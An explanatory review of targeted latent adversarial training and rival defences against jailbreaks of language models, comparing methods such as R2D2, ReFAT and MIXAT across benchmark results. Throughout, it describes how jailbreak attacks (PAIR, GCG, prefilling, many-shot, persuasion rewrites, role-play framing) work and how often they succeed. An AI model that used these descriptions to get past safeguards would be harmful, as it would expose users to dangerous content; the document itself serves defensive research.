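# Targeted latent adversarial training as a defence against jailbreaks of language models

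## Why refusal training fails and training against text attacks is expensive

Targeted latent adversarial training (targeted LAT) trains a language model to resist jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. During training, an optimiser (a procedure that adjusts numbers step by step towards a goal) alters the model's internal activations until the model starts to comply with a harmful request. The training then changes the model's weights so that it refuses despite the alteration. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2025) presented the method in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* and tried it on two of Meta's openly available models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They developed it because ordinary safety training leaves weaknesses that attackers find, and the obvious fix, training the model on the attacks themselves,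 is very slow when the attacks consist of text.

### Jailbreaks and refusal training

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content its developers trained it to refuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a wider definition in a 2026 post on its safeguards: "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". This fits how companies now protect their products. Anthropic, for example, combines safety training with separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls and offline monitoring. Targeted LAT concerns only the safety training.

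Jailbreaks remain a problem. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), records universal jailbreaks (techniques that work across a range of harmful requests) in every system the institute had tested by the end of 2025, although experts needed more time to find them in some models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, whereas the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. But an attacker can try more than once. Attempts are surely not quite independent, but if they were, fifty of them at 1.4% would give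 about an even chance of success. Scores like these measure a product's safeguards as a whole, so they cannot show how much the model's own training contributes.

The basic form of that training is refusal training (RT), which fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller dataset) to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely on harmful requests. Each training example holds a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The model assigns a probability p to each answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum of two terms. The "toward" term is −log p(refusal), which shrinks as the refusal becomes more probable. The "away" term is −log(1 − p(harmful answer)), which is close to zero when the harmful answer is improbable and grows without limit as its probability nears one. A model that refused every request would also make this sum very small, so developers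 usually mix in ordinary helpful conversations to discourage this.

Refusal training uses only the requests in its dataset. A user can phrase the same request in many other ways, and the model may not refuse those versions. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, writes that better data can help a model judge where the boundary lies, but "no model generalizes perfectly".

### Suppressed or removed?

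Sheshadri and colleagues write that earlier research "suggests" fine-tuning "largely serves to suppress rather than remove undesirable capabilities". If this hypothesis is right, a model trained to refuse harmful questions still has the ability to answer them in its weights, and jailbreaks work by getting around the refusal.

Earlier research gives it some support. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, list studies that restored dormant capabilities by pruning a model (deleting some of its weights) or fine-tuning it on a few examples. One group they cite likened fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. A newer experiment provides similar evidence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes fine-tuning three safety-trained models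 on Dolly, a dataset of harmless instructions, and then asking them harmful questions without a jailbreak. Harmfulness rose substantially in all three. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 0.300 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a copy that the researchers had pruned beforehand reached only 0.036. Pruning made much less difference for the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B (0.224 without pruning, 0.153 with it).

Nobody taught those models anything harmful during the fine-tuning, so the ability must already have been there. That alone does not show why jailbreaks work, because a jailbreak changes only the input, while fine-tuning changes the weights. Casper and colleagues also mention "shortcut learning" as a different explanation for why safety training generalises badly. In shortcut learning, the model picks up on surface features of the training examples and misses the concept of harm. Both explanations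 may be true. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) identify the underlying obstacle to settling such questions: developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

### Adversarial training and the cost of searching through text

Whichever explanation is right, a natural response is to find inputs on which the model fails and train on them. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs or internal states that an optimiser has altered to make it fail. It is a min-max problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. The inner optimisation holds the model fixed and searches the allowed alterations for the one that maximises the model's loss (its measured error). The outer optimisation adjusts the weights to minimise the loss on that worst case. The two alternate because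 each change to the weights changes the worst case.

For images the inner search is quick because pixels are numbers, and calculus gives the direction in which to nudge each of them. Text is harder to search because a language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between two others. The search can use gradients to find promising replacements, but it still has to try them out. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 twenty-token suffixes that an attacker could append to a request.

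Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) made the main attempt to train against such suffixes anyway, in *HarmBench*. HarmBench is a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. They built it because earlier papers had measured attacks in ways that could not be compared. The length of the model's generated answer alone could shift a success rate by up to 30%. They fixed that length at 512 tokens and trained a classifier to judge the answers, which agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the classifier counts as successful. A clear attempt at the harmful task counts even if, for example, the malicious code has bugs, so the ASR measures whether a model complies more than how well it does the task. Across 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences, Mazeika and colleagues found that no model withstood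 every attack, though each attack failed on at least one model.

Sheshadri and colleagues later used six tests, four of which are also in HarmBench:

- A direct request puts the harmful question to the model without any disguise.
- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly, in the light of the target's answers.
- Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there.
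- AutoPrompt searches for a string of tokens that, appended to the request, makes a harmful answer more likely.
- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) runs a similar search with a different way of selecting candidates.
- A many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of harmful questions and compliant answers before it comes to the real question.

Mazeika and colleagues chose to train against GCG because it was the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2. It was also extremely slow, taking 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to find one adversarial prompt against a model with seven billion parameters.

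Their defence, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), reduces computation by mostly continuing earlier searches instead of starting new ones. It keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts throughout training. At each step it draws eight of them, improves each with five more rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updates the weights. The update combines a toward term for a fixed refusal sentence, an away term for the harmful answer and a term for ordinary conversation. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The published run had 500 steps, so it made 4,000 of these five-round updates to prompts. Running 4,000 full searches instead, at 20 minutes each, would have taken a single A100 about 55 days.

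The resulting model, a version of Mistral 7B, resisted GCG better than any other in the comparison, but the gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that robust models may need training against several diverse attacks, which would multiply the computation they had worked to limit. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) reported in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that, in chat, the R2D2 model refused both "Tell me a story" and "Tell me how to build a bomb", yet answered the question about the bomb if the user opened with "Could you please". This looks a lot like shortcut learning, since the training prompts were mostly blunt commands and the model had apparently learned to refuse blunt commands.

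### Perturbing vectors in place of words

Adversarial training can avoid the search through text by attacking the vectors that a model computes from the text. A transformer, the design behind all the language models discussed here, first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. At every token position, each layer reads a running vector called the residual stream, computes something from it and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token. The vectors computed between input and output are the model's latent activations. Because they are continuous, like pixel values, an optimiser can follow gradients to find a perturbation, a small vector to add to the activations. A bound, ε, caps the perturbation's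 length, since without a limit the optimiser could force almost any output from the model and the training would teach it nothing.

In embedding-space adversarial training (EAT), Xhonneux and colleagues add the perturbation to the prompt's embeddings, the earliest possible point. Their optimiser takes ten gradient steps to find a perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer more probable, and the model then trains with toward and away terms while the perturbation is in place. By comparison, GCG in its default settings needs about 2,570 evaluations of the model to produce one adversarial prompt. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still gives the computation needed to find strong jailbreak prompts as the reason to work with embeddings.

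The perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any words, so a model that withstands them might not withstand prompts that somebody can type. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this, and their results were mostly favourable. They trained five models with between two and seven billion parameters, and resistance to text attacks rose considerably on average, though under the basic version of their method PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. When they fine-tuned Gemma in the same way but without the perturbations, it gained no robustness, so the perturbations were responsible for the improvement. The evidence is limited because each test covered only 40 HarmBench behaviours. Running GCG on more would have taken too much compute, which is also the obstacle to training against it.

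Casper and colleagues moved the perturbation deeper into the network. Their method, latent adversarial training, adds it to the residual stream after a chosen layer. The layers up to that point turn the prompt into activations, the optimiser adds its perturbation, and the remaining layers compute the output from the sum. The min-max problem is otherwise unchanged. The idea comes from 2018 work on image classifiers by Sankaranarayanan and others.

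Casper and colleagues perturb deeper layers because later layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form. A small perturbation there might activate the circuitry behind a failure even if nobody knows a prompt that would do so. Some of the internal states that the optimiser reaches cannot arise from any real input. Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage because it lets the training cover failures that developers have not discovered. The training could also waste effort on states that never occur, so to reduce that risk they clipped the perturbed activations to the range found in the same batch of data.

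Their results were much stronger for images than for text. On the image dataset ImageNet, LAT improved the trade-off between accuracy on normal images and accuracy under unfamiliar attacks 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. In a text classification task, LAT improved the trade-off 1.1% more than training with embedding perturbations did. In some configurations, LAT even made a language model more susceptible to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted and hoped to remove.

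This version is untargeted, which may matter a good deal for jailbreaks. The optimiser pushes the model away from the desired answer, but not towards any particular alternative. A chat model can depart from a refusal by complying or by producing nonsense, and training it to resist producing nonsense is of little use against an attacker. Casper and colleagues noted that an optimiser could aim at a specific output instead, but left this to future work. Xhonneux and colleagues did aim at specific harmful answers, but only by perturbing the embeddings.

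Targeted LAT combines the two by perturbing the hidden layers to push the model toward a specific harmful answer. Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had both worked on the untargeted version, developed it with Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and seven others. The group posted its paper in July 2024, revised it in July 2025 and published it that year in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The paper also uses the method to remove backdoors and to make a model lose specific knowledge, which is known as unlearning. On jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues claimed that the method outperformed R2D2 with orders of magnitude less compute.

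## How the activations are attacked and the model is trained to resist

A round of targeted LAT consists of an attack on the activations and an update to the weights. Both steps need examples of complying and refusing, so the method begins with a dataset of them.

### Training data

Sheshadri and colleagues built a set of triples, each consisting of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. They showed Mistral-7B examples from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions, and had it write more requests. They kept those of intermediate length, clustered them by meaning and took one from each cluster, which kept the set varied. Llama-2-7B-chat, instructed to refuse, wrote the refusals. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a variant of Mistral-7B fine-tuned to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers.

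The training requests contain no jailbreaks. The perturbation substitutes for a jailbreak, so developers do not have to collect real ones.

### Attacking the activations

It helps to cut the model at a chosen layer into a lower part, f, and an upper part, g. For a prompt x, the model normally computes g(f(x)). With a perturbation δ added at the cut, it computes g(f(x) + δ). The optimiser looks for the δ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

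attack loss = −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))

The loss falls when the model, with δ added to its activations, gives the harmful answer a higher probability or the refusal a lower one. In untargeted LAT, which protected the model less well against some attacks, the attack only makes the refusal less probable.

The search uses projected gradient descent. With the weights held fixed, the optimiser computes how the attack loss would change with each number in δ, then moves δ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the L2 norm of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) now exceeds ε, the optimiser scales δ back so that its norm equals ε. The released code takes 16 of these steps.

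δ covers only the token positions of the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues leave the answer's positions alone because the attacker and the model optimise for different answers. A vector fitted to the fortieth token of a harmful answer would make no sense in a refusal that is twenty tokens long. The perturbation still influences the whole answer, since each later position reads from the vectors at the prompt's positions.

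Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and they settled on a rule of thumb of four evenly spaced layers. For the two 32-layer Llama models, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Each layer has its own δ and its own bound, and the optimiser adjusts all the δs together. The full defence, RT-EAT-LAT, also perturbs the embeddings. In one of their unlearning experiments, however, the attack worked best immediately before the layer that the unlearning method modifies.

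### Updating the weights

The defence uses the same two answers with their roles exchanged:

defence loss = −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer))

This loss has the same toward and away terms as ordinary refusal training, except that the model computes both probabilities with δ applied to its activations. δ stays fixed while the weights change, and a new δ is found in the next round.

To keep the model from refusing everything, the training adds a benign loss on harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset, which the model processes without any perturbation. For Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned on these conversations in the usual way, which makes the dataset's own answers more probable. For Llama-3, they penalised the KL divergence between the original model and the one in training. This measures how much the two models' probabilities for every possible next token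 differ at each position.

The KL version generally gave better results. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect this is because ordinary fine-tuning pulls a model towards the quality of the answers in the dataset, which makes the model worse if it already writes better answers than those. The quality of UltraChat's answers matters less with the KL penalty, because the target is the original model's behaviour.

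### A worked example

Suppose a safety-trained model, given a harmful request, assigns a probability of 0.95 to the refusal and 0.01 to the harmful answer. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity each is the probability of a whole answer.

- Without a perturbation, the defence loss is −log 0.95 − log 0.99, or about 0.06. Ordinary refusal training would have almost nothing left to correct on this request.
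- The attack loss at the same point is −log 0.01 − log 0.05, about 7.6. The optimiser brings it down to about 0.6 by finding a δ under which the refusal has probability 0.10 and the harmful answer 0.60.
- With that δ in place, the defence loss is −log 0.10 − log 0.40, about 3.2, or roughly fifty times what it was.

The same request has therefore gone from one the model already handled well to one on which it fails badly. The slope of −log p has size 1/p, so the training signal towards refusal is also about ten times as strong at p = 0.10 as at p = 0.95.

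The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is tiny even when the model is quite inclined to give that answer. For example, a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each give about 0.00003. An away term computed from that product would be practically zero, and the model would learn practically nothing from it. Summing over tokens avoids this problem, and Sheshadri and colleagues write the away term this way for their unlearning experiments.

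### Settings, and what goes wrong

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the method can be "challenging to configure and tune". The dataset, layers and perturbation size all considerably affected their results, and they chose ε in every experiment by trying a range of values.

Later papers that use the method as a point of comparison report different settings. *INSEP* (2026), which presents a different defence, lists those of the released code: ε = 6 at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with 16 attack steps and then four weight updates in each round. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, use the same ε and the same numbers of attack steps and updates, but omit layer 30. They train for 500 steps and adjust only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added alongside the original weights. *Decoy Direction Optimization*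 (2026) tries bounds of 4, 8 and 12, and increases the number of attack steps from 16 to 32 as the bound rises. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop models from leaking information, sets ε to 2 and takes eight attack steps.

These bounds are hard to compare because the magnitude of activations varies between models and layers, so an ε of 6 may be a small perturbation in one layer and a large one in another. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) notes that a perturbation that is too strong distorts activations throughout the network and can make the model's outputs worse, while one that is too weak gives the model nothing difficult to refuse.

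One recipe can therefore have very different effects on different models. Assogba and colleagues applied theirs to four models and scored each for safety under jailbreaks and for utility, both out of 100. Qwen-2.5-7B's safety rose from 53 to 80 and its utility barely changed. Llama-3.1-8B's safety rose from 68 to nearly 100, but its utility fell from 84 to 36. Part of the utility score is the fluency of the model's replies to harmful requests, which fell from 100 to 32, so much of the apparent safety must have come from garbled text. Their published objective has no benign term, which may be part of the reason. Another may be that they list the same layer numbers for every model. Layer 24 is three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B but only just past the middle of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* avoids this by placing its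 perturbations at fixed fractions of each model's depth.

The shape of the bound is also questionable. An L2 bound allows equally long perturbations in every direction, although real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the directions to account for this when they trained a model to forget Harry Potter. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. They also switched to low-rank adapters in that experiment, so the rescaling may not have caused these differences, and they did not test rescaling on jailbreaks.

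Training can also break down numerically. Sheshadri and colleagues report that stable runs depended on mixing in ordinary fine-tuning and on handling NaNs ("not a number" values, which a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result). They do not say what produced the NaNs. The logarithms are a likely cause, because a safety-trained model often gives its refusal a probability very close to one, and the attack loss takes the logarithm of something very close to zero.

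Finally, they tried to combine LAT with R2D2, so that the model would train against adversarial text and perturbed activations at once. Training was unstable, and they left the combination to future work. This is a pity, since training against both might have covered the weaknesses that each method leaves.

### Is one harmful answer per request enough?

Targeted LAT steers each request towards one harmful answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that this makes the training examples too narrow. Real jailbreaks produce many kinds of harmful answer. The model may comply directly, play a role, describe a hypothetical scenario, write code or reply in another language. The dataset of Sheshadri and colleagues covers many topics, but a single model wrote all the harmful answers, in reply to plain requests. A model trained on it could learn to resist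 giving that kind of answer but still be easy to push into others.

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) attack refusal itself, which requires no target answer. They build on a finding by Arditi and others that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses. They compute this direction, the refusal feature, by taking the average activation at the last token of many harmful requests and subtracting the same average for harmless requests. Their method, ReFAT, removes the feature from the activations on a random share of the harmful training examples and trains the model to refuse anyway. Because the weights keep changing, it recomputes the feature every four steps from 32 requests of each kind. ReFAT needs no gradient search, so it takes much less compute than targeted LAT.

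The case for ReFAT depends on whether real jailbreaks work by suppressing this feature. Yu and colleagues took successful prompts from four attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and found that all four moved the activations away from the refusal feature. When they reset the feature to its value for the undisguised requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This is good evidence because they intervened on the feature and did not just observe a correlation. Their further claim, that removing the feature is close to the worst possible perturbation, has weaker support. They compared the refusal feature with 99 random directions, which rarely have much effect in a space of thousands of dimensions, but not with a perturbation found by an optimiser.

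Compared with the Llama-3-8B LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, ReFAT had mixed results. PAIR succeeded 11.5% of the time against ReFAT and 20.7% against the LAT model, but GCG succeeded more often against ReFAT (13.3%) than against the LAT model (9.1%). The largest gap came when the attacker removed the refusal feature, which worked 10.4% of the time against ReFAT, 45.0% against the LAT model and 53.3% against Llama-3 with no extra training. ReFAT trains the model on exactly this attack, so its low score is expected. The LAT model had been trained on thousands of optimised perturbations to the residual stream, yet it was only slightly harder to break this way than the original. This is probably partly because removing the feature changes every layer, with no limit on the size of the change. The ReFAT and LAT models were also trained on different data.

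ReFAT is also narrow. Some of the GCG prompts that still succeeded made the model answer in Italian or slang, and Yu and colleagues note that they computed the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions. Chen and colleagues add that removing one direction tends to produce direct compliance and little else.

Their own method searches for many perturbations at once, without specifying a harmful answer. It starts with 64 random directions and adds each in turn to the residual stream at layer 10 while the model processes a batch of eight harmful requests. It then measures the resulting shift in the activations at layer 20 and averages it over the batch. Averaging favours directions that have a similar effect on every request, because inconsistent shifts cancel out. The 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix, and the optimiser adjusts the directions to maximise the matrix's nuclear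 norm, the sum of its singular values.

The nuclear norm grows as the columns become longer and point in more varied directions. Two columns of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 2 if they are perpendicular, but only about 1.41 if they are identical. So the optimiser has to find directions that change the model's behaviour a lot, and in 64 different ways. The objective does not refer to harm, but it can still lead to harmful outputs because the model normally refuses harmful requests, and a large, consistent change usually means that it does something else. In one run the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% with random directions to 67% after nine steps of optimisation. Different directions led the model to write code, play a role, switch language or simply comply.

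The model then trains to refuse under all of these directions. A KL penalty on harmless prompts keeps it close to the original model. Chen and colleagues leave the perturbations in place for these prompts, which is another difference from targeted LAT.

They compared the methods on three models and seven attacks, using StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores how harmful and useful an answer is. The table gives the average score over the seven attacks, from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

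| Model | No extra training | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 5.3 |

The target-free method resisted every attack better than targeted LAT on all three models, with one exception. On Llama-3, an attack that puts examples of harmful answers in the prompt did slightly better against the target-free method (7.5) than against targeted LAT (6.8). The target-free method also refused fewer harmless requests on every model.

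The results for individual attacks partly support the objection about narrowness, since training on one kind of harmful answer carries over to some other kinds but not all. Translating requests into other languages was much less effective against targeted LAT than against the original models, even though the training answers were in English. But targeted LAT hardly helped against CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as an encrypted coding problem. On Llama-3 it lowered the score from 22.3 to 19.2, whereas the target-free method lowered it to 8.3. This attack accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between the two methods' averages on Llama-3.

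Chen and colleagues attribute their gain to the diversity of the perturbations. In their experiment on Qwen, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions out of 512 protected the model as well as training on all 512, and both worked much better than training on one targeted direction. They did not test 64 similar directions, so the experiment does not quite show that diversity explains the gain.

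The method still needs tuning. The best perturbation strength on Qwen was 15, and anything stronger weakened the defence and led to more refusals of harmless requests, but Chen and colleagues used a strength of 1.5 for Llama-3 and Mistral. They also acknowledge a limitation that all these methods share. Each method adds vectors to the activations and so explores only straight lines around the model's normal states, while the states that real jailbreaks produce may lie along curves that no fixed set of directions can follow.

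## How well the trained models resist jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues tested their defence on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-instruct with the six attacks described earlier, and strengthened the many-shot attack with a suffix from GCG. They repeated each training run with three random seeds and averaged the results. They scored the answers with the StrongREJECT grader, running on GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is safer.

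| Model and training | Direct request | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 0.000 | 0.177 | 0.277 | 0.082 | 0.168 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2, RT | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.106 | 0.111 | 0.210 | 0.102 |
| Llama-2, R2D2 | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.026 |
| Llama-2, RT-EAT | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.000 |
| Llama-2, RT-EAT-LAT | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
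| Llama-3, original | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.488 | 0.151 | 0.197 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3, RT | 0.000 | 0.143 | 0.135 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3, RT-EAT-LAT, untargeted | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.375 | 0.007 | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3, RT-EAT-LAT, targeted | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

On these figures, RT-EAT-LAT matches or beats R2D2 on every attack except AutoPrompt, where R2D2 is better by only 0.006. R2D2, which is trained against GCG suffixes, does equally well on GCG, but its scores on PAIR and prefilling are about two and a half times as high (lower is better).

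Refusal training alone gives inconsistent results. On Llama-3 it cuts the prefilling score from 0.488 to 0.135, but PAIR works better against the retrained model than against the original. On Llama-2 the GCG score also rises, although the results vary so much across the three seeds that the rise may be due to chance.

### What the hidden layers and the targets contribute

In the Llama-2 experiments, which add one ingredient at a time, embedding perturbations account for about 94% of the improvement over refusal training (RT). The average score over the six attacks falls from 0.112 for RT to 0.017 with embedding perturbations (RT-EAT) and 0.011 when hidden-layer perturbations are also added (RT-EAT-LAT). RT-EAT also beats R2D2 on PAIR and prefilling, so that advantage does not depend on LAT.

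The further gains from adding LAT to RT-EAT are smaller than the margin of error on PAIR and prefilling attacks. The drop in GCG's success rate, from 0.019 to 0.007, is somewhat better supported. RT-EAT had already left very little to improve. Sheshadri and colleagues did not report results for a model trained with latent perturbations but without embedding perturbations, and such a model might have done just as well.

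The table has no RT-EAT row for Llama-3. Llama-3's scores are much lower with RT-EAT-LAT than with RT, but without that row the results don't show how much of the drop comes from the embedding perturbations and how much from the latent ones.

Targeting makes a clear difference against prefilling and GCG. Untargeted LAT's score is more than five times as high as targeted LAT's on prefilling and more than eight times as high on GCG, and it resists both attacks less well than refusal training alone. The two versions of LAT resist direct requests, AutoPrompt and the many-shot attack about equally well. The gap is probably because untargeted perturbations seldom bring the model to the point of complying, where prefilling puts it by starting its reply with agreement.

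### How far the grader matters

Sheshadri and colleagues also graded the same attacks with HarmBench's classifier, and many of the scores were several times higher than with StrongREJECT. PAIR scores 0.089 against the original Llama-3 with StrongREJECT and 0.540 with HarmBench. For the many-shot attack on the original Llama-2, the scores are 0.208 and 0.949.

The graders measure different things. HarmBench's classifier counts any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, while StrongREJECT was designed to avoid counting failed jailbreaks as successes. Even StrongREJECT may overcount successes. When Sheshadri and colleagues read answers themselves, they estimated that in some cases most of the "successful" ones were false positives. The absolute scores therefore mean rather little, and scores from different papers are hard to compare.

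The defences rank in mostly the same order after the change of grader. RT-EAT-LAT still has the lowest average on both models, and on Llama-2 it now beats R2D2 on GCG as well (0.018 against 0.028). But the apparent benefit of the latent perturbations depends on the grader. With StrongREJECT, adding them to RT-EAT lowers the PAIR score on Llama-2 from 0.030 to 0.025, which is negligible. With HarmBench's classifier, the score falls from 0.177 to 0.050, far more than the margin of error. If both graders are right, the RT-EAT model often tried to answer PAIR's prompts but seldom gave an attacker anything useful, and the latent perturbations mainly stopped it from trying.

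Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to jailbreak their Llama-3 model by hand. They found it relatively difficult, but some prompts worked, including one that presented a request for instructions as curiosity about a history lesson.

### Tests by other researchers

*MIXAT* (2025) introduces a rival defence of the same name, which rewrites harmful requests to make them more persuasive and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. The paper compares this defence with LAT, R2D2 and embedding-space training in a harder test, using 40 HarmBench requests.

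The trained models were tested against seven attacks. Three were direct requests, PAIR and GCG. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, TAP is a branching version of PAIR, and AutoDAN generates long prompts with a genetic algorithm. The seventh attack draws on jailbreaks that people had written and shared online.

A request counts as broken if any of the seven attacks succeeds on it. This measure is sensible because an attacker needs only one method that works, and it exposes defences that work against only some attacks. Against the R2D2 model, GCG never succeeded and PAIR succeeded only 7.5% of the time, but PAP succeeded 65% of the time, and the seven attacks together broke 77.5% of the requests.

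The table gives the percentage of requests that each attack broke. The last column also counts direct requests and AutoDAN.

| Model and training | PAP | TAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 45.0 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3, EAT | 30.0 | 47.5 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3, LAT, released model | 22.5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
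| Llama-3, LAT, retrained | 30.0 | 20.0 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3, MIXAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 87.5 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 65.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, LAT with KL penalty | 62.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 45.0 | 80.0 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, LAT with fine-tuning | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 52.5 |
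| Zephyr-7B, MIXAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

The Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released did much better than the original, though 16 of the 40 requests still succeeded under at least one attack. MIXAT's developers then trained their own copy with the published code, and 27 requests succeeded. They write that they could not reproduce the released model's robustness.

Some of that gap could be luck. When they attacked the same EAT-trained Zephyr model three times with the same requests, the share of requests broken was 70%, 40% and 55%. They found that results vary most for models of middling robustness, like these LAT models. But the retrained copy did no better than the released model on any of the seven attacks and did worse on five, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The released model may have benefited from tuning choices that aren't in the code.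 A new model trained with LAT would probably perform more like the retrained copy than the released model. Assogba and colleagues also got uneven results when they trained their own LAT models.

The results on Zephyr are worse. This model had little safety training and complied with 85% of direct requests before any defence. LAT with a KL penalty left it almost as easy to break. LAT with ordinary fine-tuning did better than R2D2 but made the model much less useful. The MIXAT paper describes a steep trade-off between robustness and usefulness, which made LAT difficult to tune on Zephyr.

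These tests also allow a rough comparison between LAT and embedding perturbations on Llama-3, which Sheshadri and colleagues left out. Attacks succeeded less often overall against the retrained LAT model than against the EAT model (67.5% against 82.5%), mainly because PAIR and TAP worked about half as often. But human-written jailbreaks succeeded 52.5% of the time against LAT and only 5% against EAT, and GCG also did better against LAT. The comparison is rough because the two models also differed in their training data and settings, but it suggests that perturbing the hidden layers changes which attacks work at least as much as it reduces how many work.

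MIXAT had an advantage on PAP because it trains on PAP's rewritten requests. It also resisted TAP and PAIR better than LAT did, without training on either, though its Llama-3 model refused more harmless requests than the released LAT model did. LAT did better on a test in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of compliance. That attack succeeded 94% of the time against the original Llama-3, 8% against MIXAT and 0% against the released LAT model, which fits the many-shot scores of zero that Sheshadri and colleagues report.

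Prompts optimised against other models also had little effect. MIXAT reports that TAP, PAIR and GCG prompts developed against three versions of Zephyr each succeeded at most 7.5% of the time on the released LAT model. PAIR did better when it targeted the LAT model directly, succeeding 20% of the time, which is very close to what Yu and colleagues measured on the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues report only 3.3% for PAIR, or 9.3% with HarmBench's classifier. These differences may not reflect a mistake, because PAIR's success depends on which model rewrites the prompts and how many attempts it gets. But the two outside figures are probably a better guide to what an attacker could achieve.

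In 2024, human testers who chatted with a LAT model over several turns obtained harmful answers to 75.4% of requests, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 10.0%. Part of the reason may be that the harmful examples Sheshadri and colleagues used for training include no multi-turn conversations. A low success rate for a fixed set of automated attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a patient person or a new automated attack.

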